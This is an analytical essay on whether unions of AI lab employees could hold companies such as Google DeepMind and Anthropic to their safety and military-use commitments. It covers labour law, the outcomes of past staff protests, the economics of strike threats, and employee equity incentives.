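The National Labor Relations Board would decide most of these questions first, and it is becoming less favorable to unions. In August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm James Macy and reconfirm David Prouty as members, according to Harrison's *Republicans install anti-worker majority on NLRB* (2026). The vote gave the Board a third Republican, and by custom it takes three votes to overturn a precedent. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the members would reconsider many of the Biden-era rulings that favored unions.

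The Board's new majority began changing precedents in September, when it scrapped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Crystal Carey, the Board's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, has published a list of other precedents she wants to change. One of them restricts mandatory anti-union meetings, according to *NLRB plans mass trashing of pro-worker rules* (Gruenberg, 2026). *Trump’s NLRB Doesn’t Want to Investigate Worker Complaints* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the agency is also short of staff and has made it harder for workers to submit complaints.

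The Board could also stop working altogether. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended the rule that protected members of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) warned that a single firing could leave the Board unable to decide cases. The Board now has four members and needs at least three, so it would take two firings.

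Some unions have chosen to keep cases away from the National Labor Relations Board. A regional official ruled in September that 436 residential assistants at Stanford University could vote on a union. According to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*, the organisers withdrew on 5 October, the day before the scheduled vote, because they feared that the Board would use Stanford's appeal to take bargaining rights from student workers at every private university. Lab employees would run a similar risk if they asked the current Board to treat military work as a term of employment, because a ruling against them would also apply to staff at other labs.

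### Is the law as bad for safety unions as pessimists think?

One writer who worries about AI risk has argued that American labour law makes a union a poor tool for holding labs to their safety promises. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer, disagreed with most of this argument and persuaded the writer that a union was possible. Bruenig is right about that, since most researchers at an American lab could form a union and make their employer bargain with it. Some of the writer's specific legal points are stronger than others.

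A union can raise business strategy and corporate governance in negotiations, and the company can agree to discuss them. But the company can also refuse, and the union has no lawful way to force it. A union therefore cannot make a lab negotiate over its safety policy if the lab does not want to.

Not everyone who leads a team is barred, because it depends on what authority the person has. Supervisors may join a union as individuals, though the employer need not bargain with the union about them. The exclusion of managers may be the bigger obstacle for senior researchers, and the pessimist could have made more of it.

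The pessimist describes *Mackay Radio* correctly and mentions the exception for strikes against unlawful conduct. Whether a lab could replace its best researchers is a practical question, and the ruling does not make replacements easier to find. The pessimist also points out that many researchers are in the United States on work visas. Striking does not by itself end status under the common H-1B visa, but a worker who loses the job generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. These researchers therefore have good reason to be cautious about striking, even when the law protects them.

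### One demand in both systems

Suppose a union wants "no work on autonomous targeting" (software that picks targets and directs weapons at them without a person approving each one). It could ask for its members to have the right to refuse such work, or for a veto on supplying models to anyone for that purpose.

| Question | Refusal right | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Must a British employer negotiate? | No | No |
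| Can a British union lawfully strike for it? | Probably | Probably not |
| Must an American employer negotiate? | Probably | No |
| Does American law protect a strike for it? | Probably, if staff walk out completely | Probably not |

In Britain, DeepMind could decline to discuss either version. The union could then ballot its members on the right to refuse military work and argue, as the teachers did in 2003, that the dispute was about their duties. Its case would be stronger if managers had assigned someone to that work. If nobody in London had been asked to do it, Google could say that the demand was a way of attacking the Pentagon contract, and would cite *Mercury*.

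An American union would have a better claim to bargain over the right to refuse military work, because job duties are normally a mandatory subject of bargaining. No lab has tested this. The company would probably reply that it sells one general model, so letting employees refuse military work would let them stop the sale. That reply is stronger against a clause covering everyone who improves the main model than against one covering only the engineers who adapt it for weapons.

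The veto could put an American union in more serious trouble. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo. In *Longshoremen v. Allied International* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal secondary boycott, which pressures one business to stop dealing with another, and that the political motive was no defence. Lab staff could argue that they object to the lab's own conduct, whereas the dockworkers had no complaint against the shipping companies. That argument might succeed, but a union that lost could owe damages.

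### What a lab may agree to

A willing employer can go much further than the law requires. Most union recognition in Britain has been voluntary, according to A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar*. A voluntary agreement can cover any lawful subject, so DeepMind could agree to consult staff before it signs a military contract, give them a place in its ethics reviews, or let them refuse certain projects.

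The difference between job duties and company policy would still matter after an agreement was reached. British collective agreements are not legally binding unless they say so in writing. A right to refuse work can still become binding if it becomes part of each employee's contract, as terms on pay and duties often do. A promise about whom the company sells to generally cannot become binding this way, because it is not a term of anyone's job.

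American employers can also put permissive subjects into a union contract. In December 2023, ZeniMax, a games company owned by Microsoft, reached a tentative agreement with its union that included Microsoft's published AI principles and required the company to notify the union when AI might affect its members' work. A lab could put its safety commitment in a contract in the same way. If the lab broke that commitment while the contract was in force, the union could sue or go to arbitration, but usually could not complain to the labor board. Once the contract expired, the lab could refuse to discuss the subject again.

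A clause that bars sales to the Pentagon by name might be unlawful even if both the lab and the union want it, because American law prohibits most agreements in which an employer promises a union that it will stop doing business with someone else. A clause that bars autonomous targeting for every customer would be legally safer, because it limits the product without singling out a buyer. Neither clause would release a lab from a contract it had already signed with the Pentagon.

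## How could organised staff make a lab keep its promises?

Organised staff could make a lab keep a promise by ensuring that breaking it would hurt the lab more than keeping it. One researcher can rarely do that by resigning, but several hundred might by threatening to stop work together, if management believes them.

### Why a lab's promises are hard to rely on

Economists call it a commitment problem when someone makes a promise that they will later have good reason to break, and nobody can hold them to it. A lab that is hiring gains from a reputation for caution, because many researchers care what happens to their work. A few years later, those researchers have settled in and hold unvested equity, meaning shares or options that they lose if they leave before a set date, so the promise does less for the lab. Keeping it may also hurt the lab far more than anyone expected if a rival pulls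 ahead or a government demands fewer restrictions.

An employee who sees this happening can object or leave. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, did both, as he describes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Before Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026, he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never got back to him. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign, according to his longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Google did not announce the deal internally, so Turner learned of it from a group chat. He left in June, and the agreement stayed in force.

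Turner thinks Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, could have stopped the contract alone. Dean helps lead the Gemini project and had publicly opposed autonomous weapons. Turner asked him over lunch to threaten to resign. He guesses that Dean never made the threat, because the contract would otherwise contain at least some binding limits. The lack of such limits is weak evidence, because Google might have heard the threat and signed anyway. But the story suggests that the few people who could change a decision alone are senior executives, who may be the least willing to try.

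Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, did win a concession by making public a contract term that barred researchers from criticising DeepMind for life. By 5 November, Google had said it would ease the clause for new hires, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Steinhorn reported in December that the company was looking at changing existing contracts as well. Google could give way easily because the clause had become an embarrassment and softening it lost the company no customers.

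Turner concludes that society cannot count on principled individuals to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch argued similarly in a June 2026 essay that trust is not governance.

### Three promises and how they ended

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The founders had turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, because they doubted that Mark Zuckerberg shared their ethical concerns. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Zuckerberg had refused to put DeepMind's technology under an independent ethics board. Google agreed to a board and promised that armed forces would never use the technology. The agreement is not public, but according to Turner, Hassabis has described the military condition as "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence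 purposes".

The ethics board met once, in 2015. Two years later DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google, but they stayed after it responded by raising pay and share awards for them and their staff. By then the people who had negotiated the condition on military work were Google executives. Researchers who had joined DeepMind because of that condition were not parties to the deal, so they probably had no way to enforce it.

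The second promise was Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, made after the Project Maven protests of 2018. Google removed both prohibitions on 4 February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military work to keep building advanced AI. Hassabis said no. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not win out, and that DeepMind therefore needed to work with governments. He also pointed out that anyone can now download capable models from other developers for free. He said DeepMind would concentrate on areas where it had special expertise, such as cyber defence and biosecurity.

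Hassabis added, "Nothing's changed about our principles," because the company had always weighed benefits against the risk of harm. Turner answers that a company cannot delete two prohibitions and claim to have changed nothing. Hassabis's statement makes sense if the principle was only ever to weigh benefits and harms carefully, but then the principle never ruled anything out, and staff who had relied on the ban on weapons were relying on the part that Google could delete.

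In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with a list of what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do but says it cannot commit to doing alone.

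Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the main reason. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

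In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build without government help. For example, it cited a RAND report which found that nobody can currently meet the highest standard for protecting a model from theft by the most capable states.

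According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic can fairly reply that it had always called the policy a living document and that it explained the change openly. It also took on new duties, including a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. But the 2023 promise mattered because it covered cases where Anthropic would rather not pause.

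On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) says that employees can formally report suspected violations and, since February, make informal inquiries. These channels help if managers break the current policy, but they give staff no say when the company rewrites it, as it did four times between February and May 2026. An April revision gave new powers over outside reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, but gave staff no equivalent powers.

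Google and Anthropic both justified their changes by pointing to what others were doing. A union can make it harder for its own employer to use that argument, but it cannot stop the argument from being true.

### Where the leverage comes from

The case for a union rests on how hard it is to replace the people who build frontier models. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this case in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (November 2026). Lovely points to pay packages of up to a billion dollars as a sign of how much the labs value these people. Replacements are hard to find partly because the work changes so fast. Steinhorn suggests that a lab could have moved on to a new model by the time it had trained a newcomer on the old one.

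Tech workers in general have lost bargaining power. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), labour organiser JS Tan says employers used to offer perks and freedom because unhappy staff could easily find another job. He thinks this changed in 2022, when higher interest rates made companies less willing to spend and many executives decided to rein in politically active staff. They laid off people working on AI ethics and content moderation, among others. *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (Jacobin, 2026), an interview with Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who co-wrote a book on the industry, lists AI as another cause of the decline.

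Both descriptions can be right because they concern different people. A specialist in training large models may have more job offers than ever while an ordinary software engineer has fewer. The bargaining unit at DeepMind could well include both. If it does, the union would get most of its power from the specialists, who need its protection least.

### What it takes to deter a breach

Suppose a lab would gain $600 million by breaking a promise, for instance by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests. Suppose also that each researcher who resigns costs the lab $5 million in recruitment and lost progress. These figures are invented to illustrate the problem.

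If one researcher resigns, the lab loses $5 million and gains $600 million, so it breaks the promise. If 300 resign, it loses $1.5 billion and would have done better to keep its word. Management has to decide before it knows whether they will go, however. A threat deters a breach only if

*chance that staff carry it out × cost to the lab if they do > value of the breach.*

With 300 people, the chance has to be higher than 40%, because 40% of $1.5 billion is $600 million. A research strike might cost the lab less than mass resignation and still work better. Suppose that such a strike by the same 300 people would cost $75 million a week and last ten weeks:

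| Threat | Cost to the lab if staff carry it out | Chance that they do | Expected cost | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One resignation | $5 million | 100% | $5 million | No |
| 300 resignations | $1.5 billion | 20% | $300 million | No |
| 300 resignations | $1.5 billion | 50% | $750 million | Yes |
| Ten-week research strike by 300 | $750 million | 50% | $375 million | No |
| Ten-week research strike by 300 | $750 million | 90% | $675 million | Yes |

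A threat to strike may be more believable than a threat to resign because each person gives up less. Someone who resigns might lose $2 million in unvested equity, while a striker on a $500,000 salary would lose just under $100,000 over ten weeks without pay. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that many lab employees would ever give up their unvested options. People who resign also lose their bargaining power over the employer, a problem raised in the same discussion, whereas strikers can return to work and strike again.

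A threat to resign is also hard to believe because of its timing. Once the lab has released the model, leaving will not undo the release but will still cost each employee a lot of money, so management can guess that many who promised to go will reconsider. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, which *Should You Honor an AI’s Picket Line?* (2026) cites as a sign of employees' influence, but that case was unusual because they could still hope to reverse the decision they objected to.

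A union could make staff more likely to act. Suppose each of 300 staff would strike only if at least 200 colleagues did too. Without a vote, all of them may stay at work because nobody knows how many others are willing. If 280 vote for a strike in a ballot, they learn that enough colleagues are willing. A union can also build a fund to replace some lost pay, and a short strike over a small breach would show management that its members will carry out their threats.

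Even a believable threat can fail, because the lab may pay people to stay. If it offered each of the 300 a $1 million bonus and all of them accepted, it would spend $300 million and still gain more than it spent. The lab would lose overall only if more than 75 refused the money and left, counting both the cost of their departures and the bonuses paid to the rest. Google's response to DeepMind's founders in 2017 suggests that companies know this tactic.

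Breaking a promise may also be worth more to a lab than the revenue from the contract itself. Google's revenue from the Pentagon agreement may be modest, but if Google had refused, the government might have shut it out of federal contracts, as it did with Anthropic. A lab that feared losing $2 billion this way would break its promise even if it were certain that 300 people would leave.

Finally, staff have to know that a breach is coming. Turner and his colleagues heard of the Pentagon agreement after Google had signed it. A union could ask for advance notice of such contracts, which may help it more than a larger strike fund. It is often hard to say what counts as a breach of a safety commitment. If Anthropic's own testers cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, its staff are unlikely to agree that it is time to strike. They would find it easier to unite against the deletion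 of a written promise, because anyone can see that it has happened.

### How a research strike would work

DeepMind organisers have described a secret version of the research strike. Staff would keep making small updates to products such as Gemini so that managers would not notice the important work had stopped, according to a Guardian report that Lovely quotes. Research is unpredictable and most experiments fail, so a manager may not be able to tell a deliberately unproductive month from an unlucky one.

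Secrecy protects the strikers but makes the strike much less effective, because a company cannot give in to pressure it does not know about. In Britain, a union has to hold a ballot and notify the employer for a strike to be legally protected, so a secret slowdown would be little more than a collective breach of contract. An open research strike, with stated demands and an end date, has a better chance of changing a decision.

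The strikers would also need to choose which work to stop. The people who test models for dangerous abilities or watch for misuse may be the most willing to take part. But if they stopped work, a lab in a hurry might release the model without their results. A strike meant to enforce a safety commitment should therefore let testing and monitoring continue and stop the work that makes the next model more capable. That takes the support of the researchers and engineers who train the main models, who may well be less worried about safety than the testers.

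A research strike would probably take weeks to affect the lab. Customers would keep using the existing models, and a large training run can continue for some time with few people watching it. The strike would hurt most shortly before a major training run or release, when a delay could let a rival get ahead. There is no public record of a research strike at a frontier lab so far, though one may have succeeded in secret.

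### What happened to staff who protested without a union

In April 2024, Google employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. It said those dismissed had disrupted its offices, while organisers said some had only been nearby. The protesters were far fewer than those who had opposed Project Maven in 2018, and managers worried less than they had then about upsetting other staff.

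A recognised union would probably have helped anyone Google had wrongly identified, since union contracts usually require a good reason for dismissal and allow an appeal. It would have done less for those who did occupy an executive's office, because employers can normally discipline people for that, whatever the protest is about.

Microsoft's record in 2025 is more encouraging for protesters, though some lost their jobs. A staff group called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service) campaigned against the company's work for the Israeli military. Microsoft dismissed employees who interrupted company events in the spring, and four more in August after protests that included a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. In September, it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

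The protests may have contributed, but in August the Guardian and two partner publications had also reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said a company review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and thanked the newspaper. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel. The campaigners therefore won where a written rule existed and journalists had evidence that a customer was breaking it.

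That result supports a narrower union demand, because staff may find it easier to hold a company to a clear rule it has already published than to make it give up a customer. It also shows how much enforcement depends on information. If an army runs a model on a classified network, neither staff nor reporters may ever obtain comparable evidence.

Open letters have been safer for employees than sit-ins, but have achieved less. Earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a joint letter against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Lovely. Both companies still made agreements with the Pentagon. Employees risk little by signing a letter, so management can't tell much from it about how many would be willing to strike.

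### Would a rival supply what one lab refuses?

Even if a union wins, the military may just get the same work from another company. When Google left Project Maven, the software company Palantir took over the work, and the military later used Anthropic's models through the same programme. The Pentagon could replace Google again today, because several other suppliers have accepted similar terms.

If another supplier can take over the work, how much a refusal matters depends on what the staff want. Those who only want no part in building weapons get that result whoever takes over. For those who want fewer people to die, it matters whether the replacement is worse, later or more expensive. Suppliers are not perfectly interchangeable. Lovely reported in May that the government was becoming more dependent on Anthropic, even after blacklisting it, because of the hacking abilities of the company's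 then-unreleased Mythos model. A refusal by the lab with the best model for a task could therefore cause real delay. If five companies have good enough models, a refusal by one probably achieves little beyond setting an example.

Lovely answers that the rivals' employees have leverage too, and that a success at one company would encourage them. This is possible, but nobody has shown it so far. Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 did not lead staff at Palantir to secure a similar withdrawal.

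Rivals pose a more serious problem for safety commitments than for limits on military work. A lab that turns down a military contract loses a customer, but one that stops training new models for six months may lose its place at the frontier, and with it some of its influence over how others build AI. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping its old pause commitment. A union that forced a single lab to pause would impose the outcome that Anthropic says could make the world less safe, so staff who find the company's reasoning convincing will not strike to force a pause.

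An open-ended pause could make a lab lose its position to competitors, but finishing safety tests before a release, publishing the results or giving outside reviewers full access may set it back only days or weeks. A union could therefore press for these three steps at one company without having to persuade its members that the whole industry will follow.

### Organising at several labs at once

*Unions for AI safety?* proposes that workers at several labs organise together so that they could slow all of those labs down at the same time. No lab would then fall behind the others because its own staff had acted. This would answer much of the rival-supplier objection, but organising workers across several labs is far harder than organising one office.

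British staff can lawfully strike only in a dispute with their own employer, so DeepMind's union could not call a strike in support of colleagues at OpenAI. The union at each lab would need its own members and its own dispute. Secrecy also makes coordination difficult, because employees of competing labs cannot freely tell each other what they are training or when they plan to release it.

Their worries differ as well. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic staff are more faithful to their chief executive and his mission than people at other labs are to theirs. In London the main issue is military use. Workers who object to different things may find it hard to agree on when to strike.

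The union at each lab could ask its employer for the same conditional promise, such as "we will delay models above this threshold if the other leading labs do too". Anthropic has already adopted some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that competitors are acting similarly. Staff at the other labs could help provide that confidence by reporting breaches, if their contracts and the law allow it. Such a promise also makes a strike easier to justify, because a lab that broke it could not say it was only keeping up with the others.

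Even then, the arrangement would cover only companies whose staff can organise. Unions in London and San Francisco have no influence over developers in China, where workers cannot form independent unions. The best Chinese models were a few months behind the best American ones in late 2026, so a long pause by the Western labs would give Chinese developers the lead unless governments acted as well.

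### What happens as AI does more of the research

Researchers at frontier labs are building systems that may eventually replace them. Lovely expects their leverage to disappear once AI can do AI research on its own, so he urges them to use it before then. In May, some people in the field were predicting full automation by the end of 2026, but he thought it would take longer.

Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and reported that they completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

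Automation may increase the leverage of staff at Anthropic for a while, so these numbers do not mean that they have already lost a quarter of it. A researcher who directs dozens of AI agents is responsible for more of the lab's progress than one who writes code by hand, so the lab loses more when that person stops. In the earlier example, if the cost of each departure rose from $5 million to $8 million, the threat by 300 people would work if the chance of their leaving were above 25%. If AI could take over most of what those people do, the cost might fall to $1 million each. The lab would then break the $600 million promise even if it were certain that all 300 would leave, because it would lose only $300 million.

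Nobody knows when the first effect will give way to the second, and it will probably happen at different times for different jobs. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code to run models for customers. A strike by the engineers who write that code might therefore still work when a strike by the people who monitor training runs no longer would.

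The strikers would also have to persuade the lab not to use its AI agents to fill in for them, or find a way to stop it. The agents are unlikely to join the strike. *Should You Honor an AI’s Picket Line?* argues that AI systems will find it harder than people to gain leverage over the companies that run them, even when their work is just as important.

This gives staff a reason to seek promises that will outlast their bargaining power. A three-year contract won by an American union in early 2027 would come up for renewal in early 2030, almost two years after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. By then, the lab might have little reason to sign it again.

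## Would staff who own shares vote to slow down?

Staff who own shares have a financial reason to vote against any delay that would lower the share price, and at Anthropic the sums are now very large. But that reason might not decide a union ballot, because much depends on what else the staff own, what they plan to do with the money and how dangerous they think the next model is. The closest thing to a test is the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI. Staff may have been protecting the value of their shares, but several other explanations fit just as well.

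### How labs pay in shares

Besides a salary, lab researchers usually receive equity in one of two forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, while a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share on a future date. Both usually vest over about four years, meaning the employee earns them in instalments, often with nothing until the end of the first year. Someone with a $4 million grant who leaves after two years forfeits about half of it.

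Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because they have no public market. Staff mostly have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges at a set price. Management decides when to hold one, who can take part and how much each person may sell. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026.

OpenAI is still private. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Li's *IPO前再套现*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reported that current and former staff sold about $7 billion of shares in the summer of 2026, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. OpenAI had confidentially filed a prospectus in June, but Sarycheva's *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*, a Russian report, said the listing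 might be delayed until 2027.

Anthropic went first, filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and starting to trade on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, as Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second.

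Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under employee options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. At $83 a share, they are worth $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The total doesn't subtract the roughly $5 billion that staff must pay to exercise their options, at an average of $2.91 a share.

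The average is also misleading because early employees hold so much. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and that 600 have more than $100 million. If all of them still work there, the median employee has about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

A listing lets staff sell their shares to anyone, but not all at once. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). The rest become available in stages, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), with the next release on 15 December, three more by early February, and others after each set of results over the next year. Staff cannot sell unvested equity during this time. They can also now follow the share price, so they will know within minutes how much investors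 think a delay has cost them.

### What a delay would cost one engineer

The objection is that a union whose members hold shares has a financial reason to oppose a delay that lowers the share price. This can be true even if nobody is greedy or careless, but the objection holds only if the delay does lower the price and members care more about the loss than about what the delay would achieve.

An engineer with $4 million in unvested stock units might have to vote on whether their union should press for a six-month delay. If the delay went ahead and investors cut the company's value by 15% in response, the engineer would lose $600,000 before tax. That is more than a year's pay even at Anthropic, where Fortune (2026) reports base salaries above $400,000.

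Options can make the loss much worse. If the share price falls 15%, from $83 to $70.55, an option to buy at $2.91 loses about 16% of its immediate value, much like a share. But an option to buy at $70 falls from $13 to 55 cents, a loss of 96%. So if a lab pays new staff in options priced near the current market value, they may have the most to fear from a delay.

The same fall means different things to people in different positions:

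| The engineer's position | Loss from the delay | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million unvested and no other wealth | $600,000 | 15% of everything the engineer has |
| The same, plus $6 million in other investments | $600,000 | 6% of everything the engineer has |
| $4 million unvested, with a pledge to give away 80% | $600,000 | $120,000 for the engineer, $480,000 for charities |
| $4 million in Alphabet shares, if AI models make up a fifth of Alphabet's value | $120,000 | 3% of the holding |

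Diversification doesn't reduce the loss on unvested shares, but it makes that loss easier to bear. An employee who has already sold shares and bought a house can afford to vote for caution. As Anthropic's restrictions on sales expire during 2027, the objection should weaken somewhat there, unless large new grants replace the shares staff have sold. But anyone who puts the proceeds into a broad stock fund will own a good deal of Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, so the fund will protect them if only their own lab slows down, but much less if the whole industry does.

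The bottom row of the table applies to Google DeepMind, whose staff receive shares in Alphabet. Alphabet also earns money from search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing, so a delay that cut the value of its AI business by 15% would barely change their pay. Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to Dina, so it would recover a little if DeepMind's customers moved there. The objection is therefore weakest at DeepMind, the one frontier lab where a union has asked for recognition, and strongest at Anthropic, where the value of the shares depends almost entirely on AI.

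Pledges to donate are common at Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches staff donations, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026), a regional AI newsletter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that employees had individually pledged shares worth billions of dollars. A pledge makes the vote less selfish, but staff still have an incentive to oppose the delay, since the charities would lose $480,000. An engineer who means to spend that money on AI safety research could sincerely conclude that a high share price makes the world safer, and vote against the delay.

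### When fear outweighs the money

Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Suppose the engineer agrees and thinks a six-month delay would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills everyone. How large would the reduction have to be to justify losing $600,000?

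American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. An engineer who used that figure and cared about nobody else would want the delay to cut the risk by at least 4.6 percentage points, because 4.6% of $13 million is about $600,000, which is what the delay would cost the engineer. Counting a partner and two children equally lowers the threshold to about 1.2 points. For someone who gives strangers any real weight, it falls almost to zero. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average, and the engineer would give up less than eight cents per life.

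Shares should therefore influence staff who are sceptical about the danger or think mainly of themselves, but have little effect on an altruist who believes the delay would work. Many worried researchers doubt that it would, because a rival might use the six months to overtake a more careful lab. They could vote against the delay for reasons unrelated to their shares, and an outsider couldn't tell their votes from selfish ones.

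In a secret ballot, each employee also has a small expected loss from voting for a delay. If 1,000 people vote and opinion is evenly split, one vote has about a 2.5% chance of deciding the result. The engineer's expected loss is then about $15,000, and much less if either side is clearly ahead. An employee who resigns over the same issue forfeits all of the unvested $4 million. People can therefore vote for measures they would never give up their own shares to support, though they may hesitate again when the union asks them to strike.

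Union members also get one vote each, whereas shareholders' voting power depends on how many shares they hold. On the estimates for Anthropic, the 600 richest employees hold at least $60 billion, more than a quarter of the staff equity pool, but they would have only 11% of the votes in a union of all 5,300. Including support staff with small grants would reduce the richest employees' influence further, but even the typical member at Anthropic would probably be a millionaire with most of their wealth in one company.

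### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put OpenAI's headcount at 770, so more than 90% of the staff signed. They demanded that the remaining directors resign, that the company appoint new independent directors, and that Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, return. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

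Staff with vested shares were defending a large payment that they expected within weeks. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its valuation at the start of the year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned.

The share sale probably doesn't fully explain the signatures, given how many employees were new. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, according to Pasricha, so at least 395 of the 770 had joined since then. Under the usual terms, nothing vests in the first year, so none of these newcomers would have had shares to sell in November. Fewer than 70 employees refused to sign, so well over 300 of the signatures came from people who probably could not have taken part in the sale. They did have unvested equity, however, which would have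 become worthless if the company collapsed.

Other motives explain the signatures at least as well as the share sale does. The directors had given almost no explanation for dismissing Altman, and staff accused them in the letter of being incapable of overseeing the company. Staff also wrote that the directors had told senior managers that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Many staff admired Altman. Others may have feared for their jobs or visas, or signed because nearly everyone around them had. Threatening to leave also carried little financial risk, since Microsoft had promised to match their pay. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter himself, which the share sale does not easily explain. Because almost everyone signed, nobody can check whether people with more equity were more likely to sign.

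The staff were not voting on a delay. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Most employees would probably have rejected anyone but Altman, so their rejection of Shear is weak evidence that they wanted speed, even though he had publicly favoured slowing AI development.

So the revolt is poor evidence about how staff would vote on a six-month delay. It should still worry supporters of a safety union, because the most effective collective action lab employees have taken removed most of OpenAI's directors, who had a legal duty to put the company's mission ahead of its investors.

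### Are staff more cautious than their managers?

Very little evidence directly compares how much workers and management at AI labs care about safety. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* reported, based on conversations at major labs, that workers seemed less concerned about safety than management. The commenter called this a small amount of data. It also predates GPT-5, and the labs have since hired thousands of people. Another commenter who had talked to lab staff, writing under *Unions for AI safety?*, suggested that many researchers simply enjoy working at the frontier, and recalled people leaving Google for OpenAI because they found Google too slow.

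Another commenter in the first discussion used incentives to argue the opposite. A company that releases a powerful model early keeps most of the profit, while everyone shares the danger. Managers therefore gain by talking about caution more than they practise it. Workers without stock options get little of the profit and the same share of the danger, so they should prefer to go slower. The argument is sound, but it applies to few of the people who train frontier models. It applies better to contractors such as the Accenture staff who work on Google's products, but they have far less leverage.

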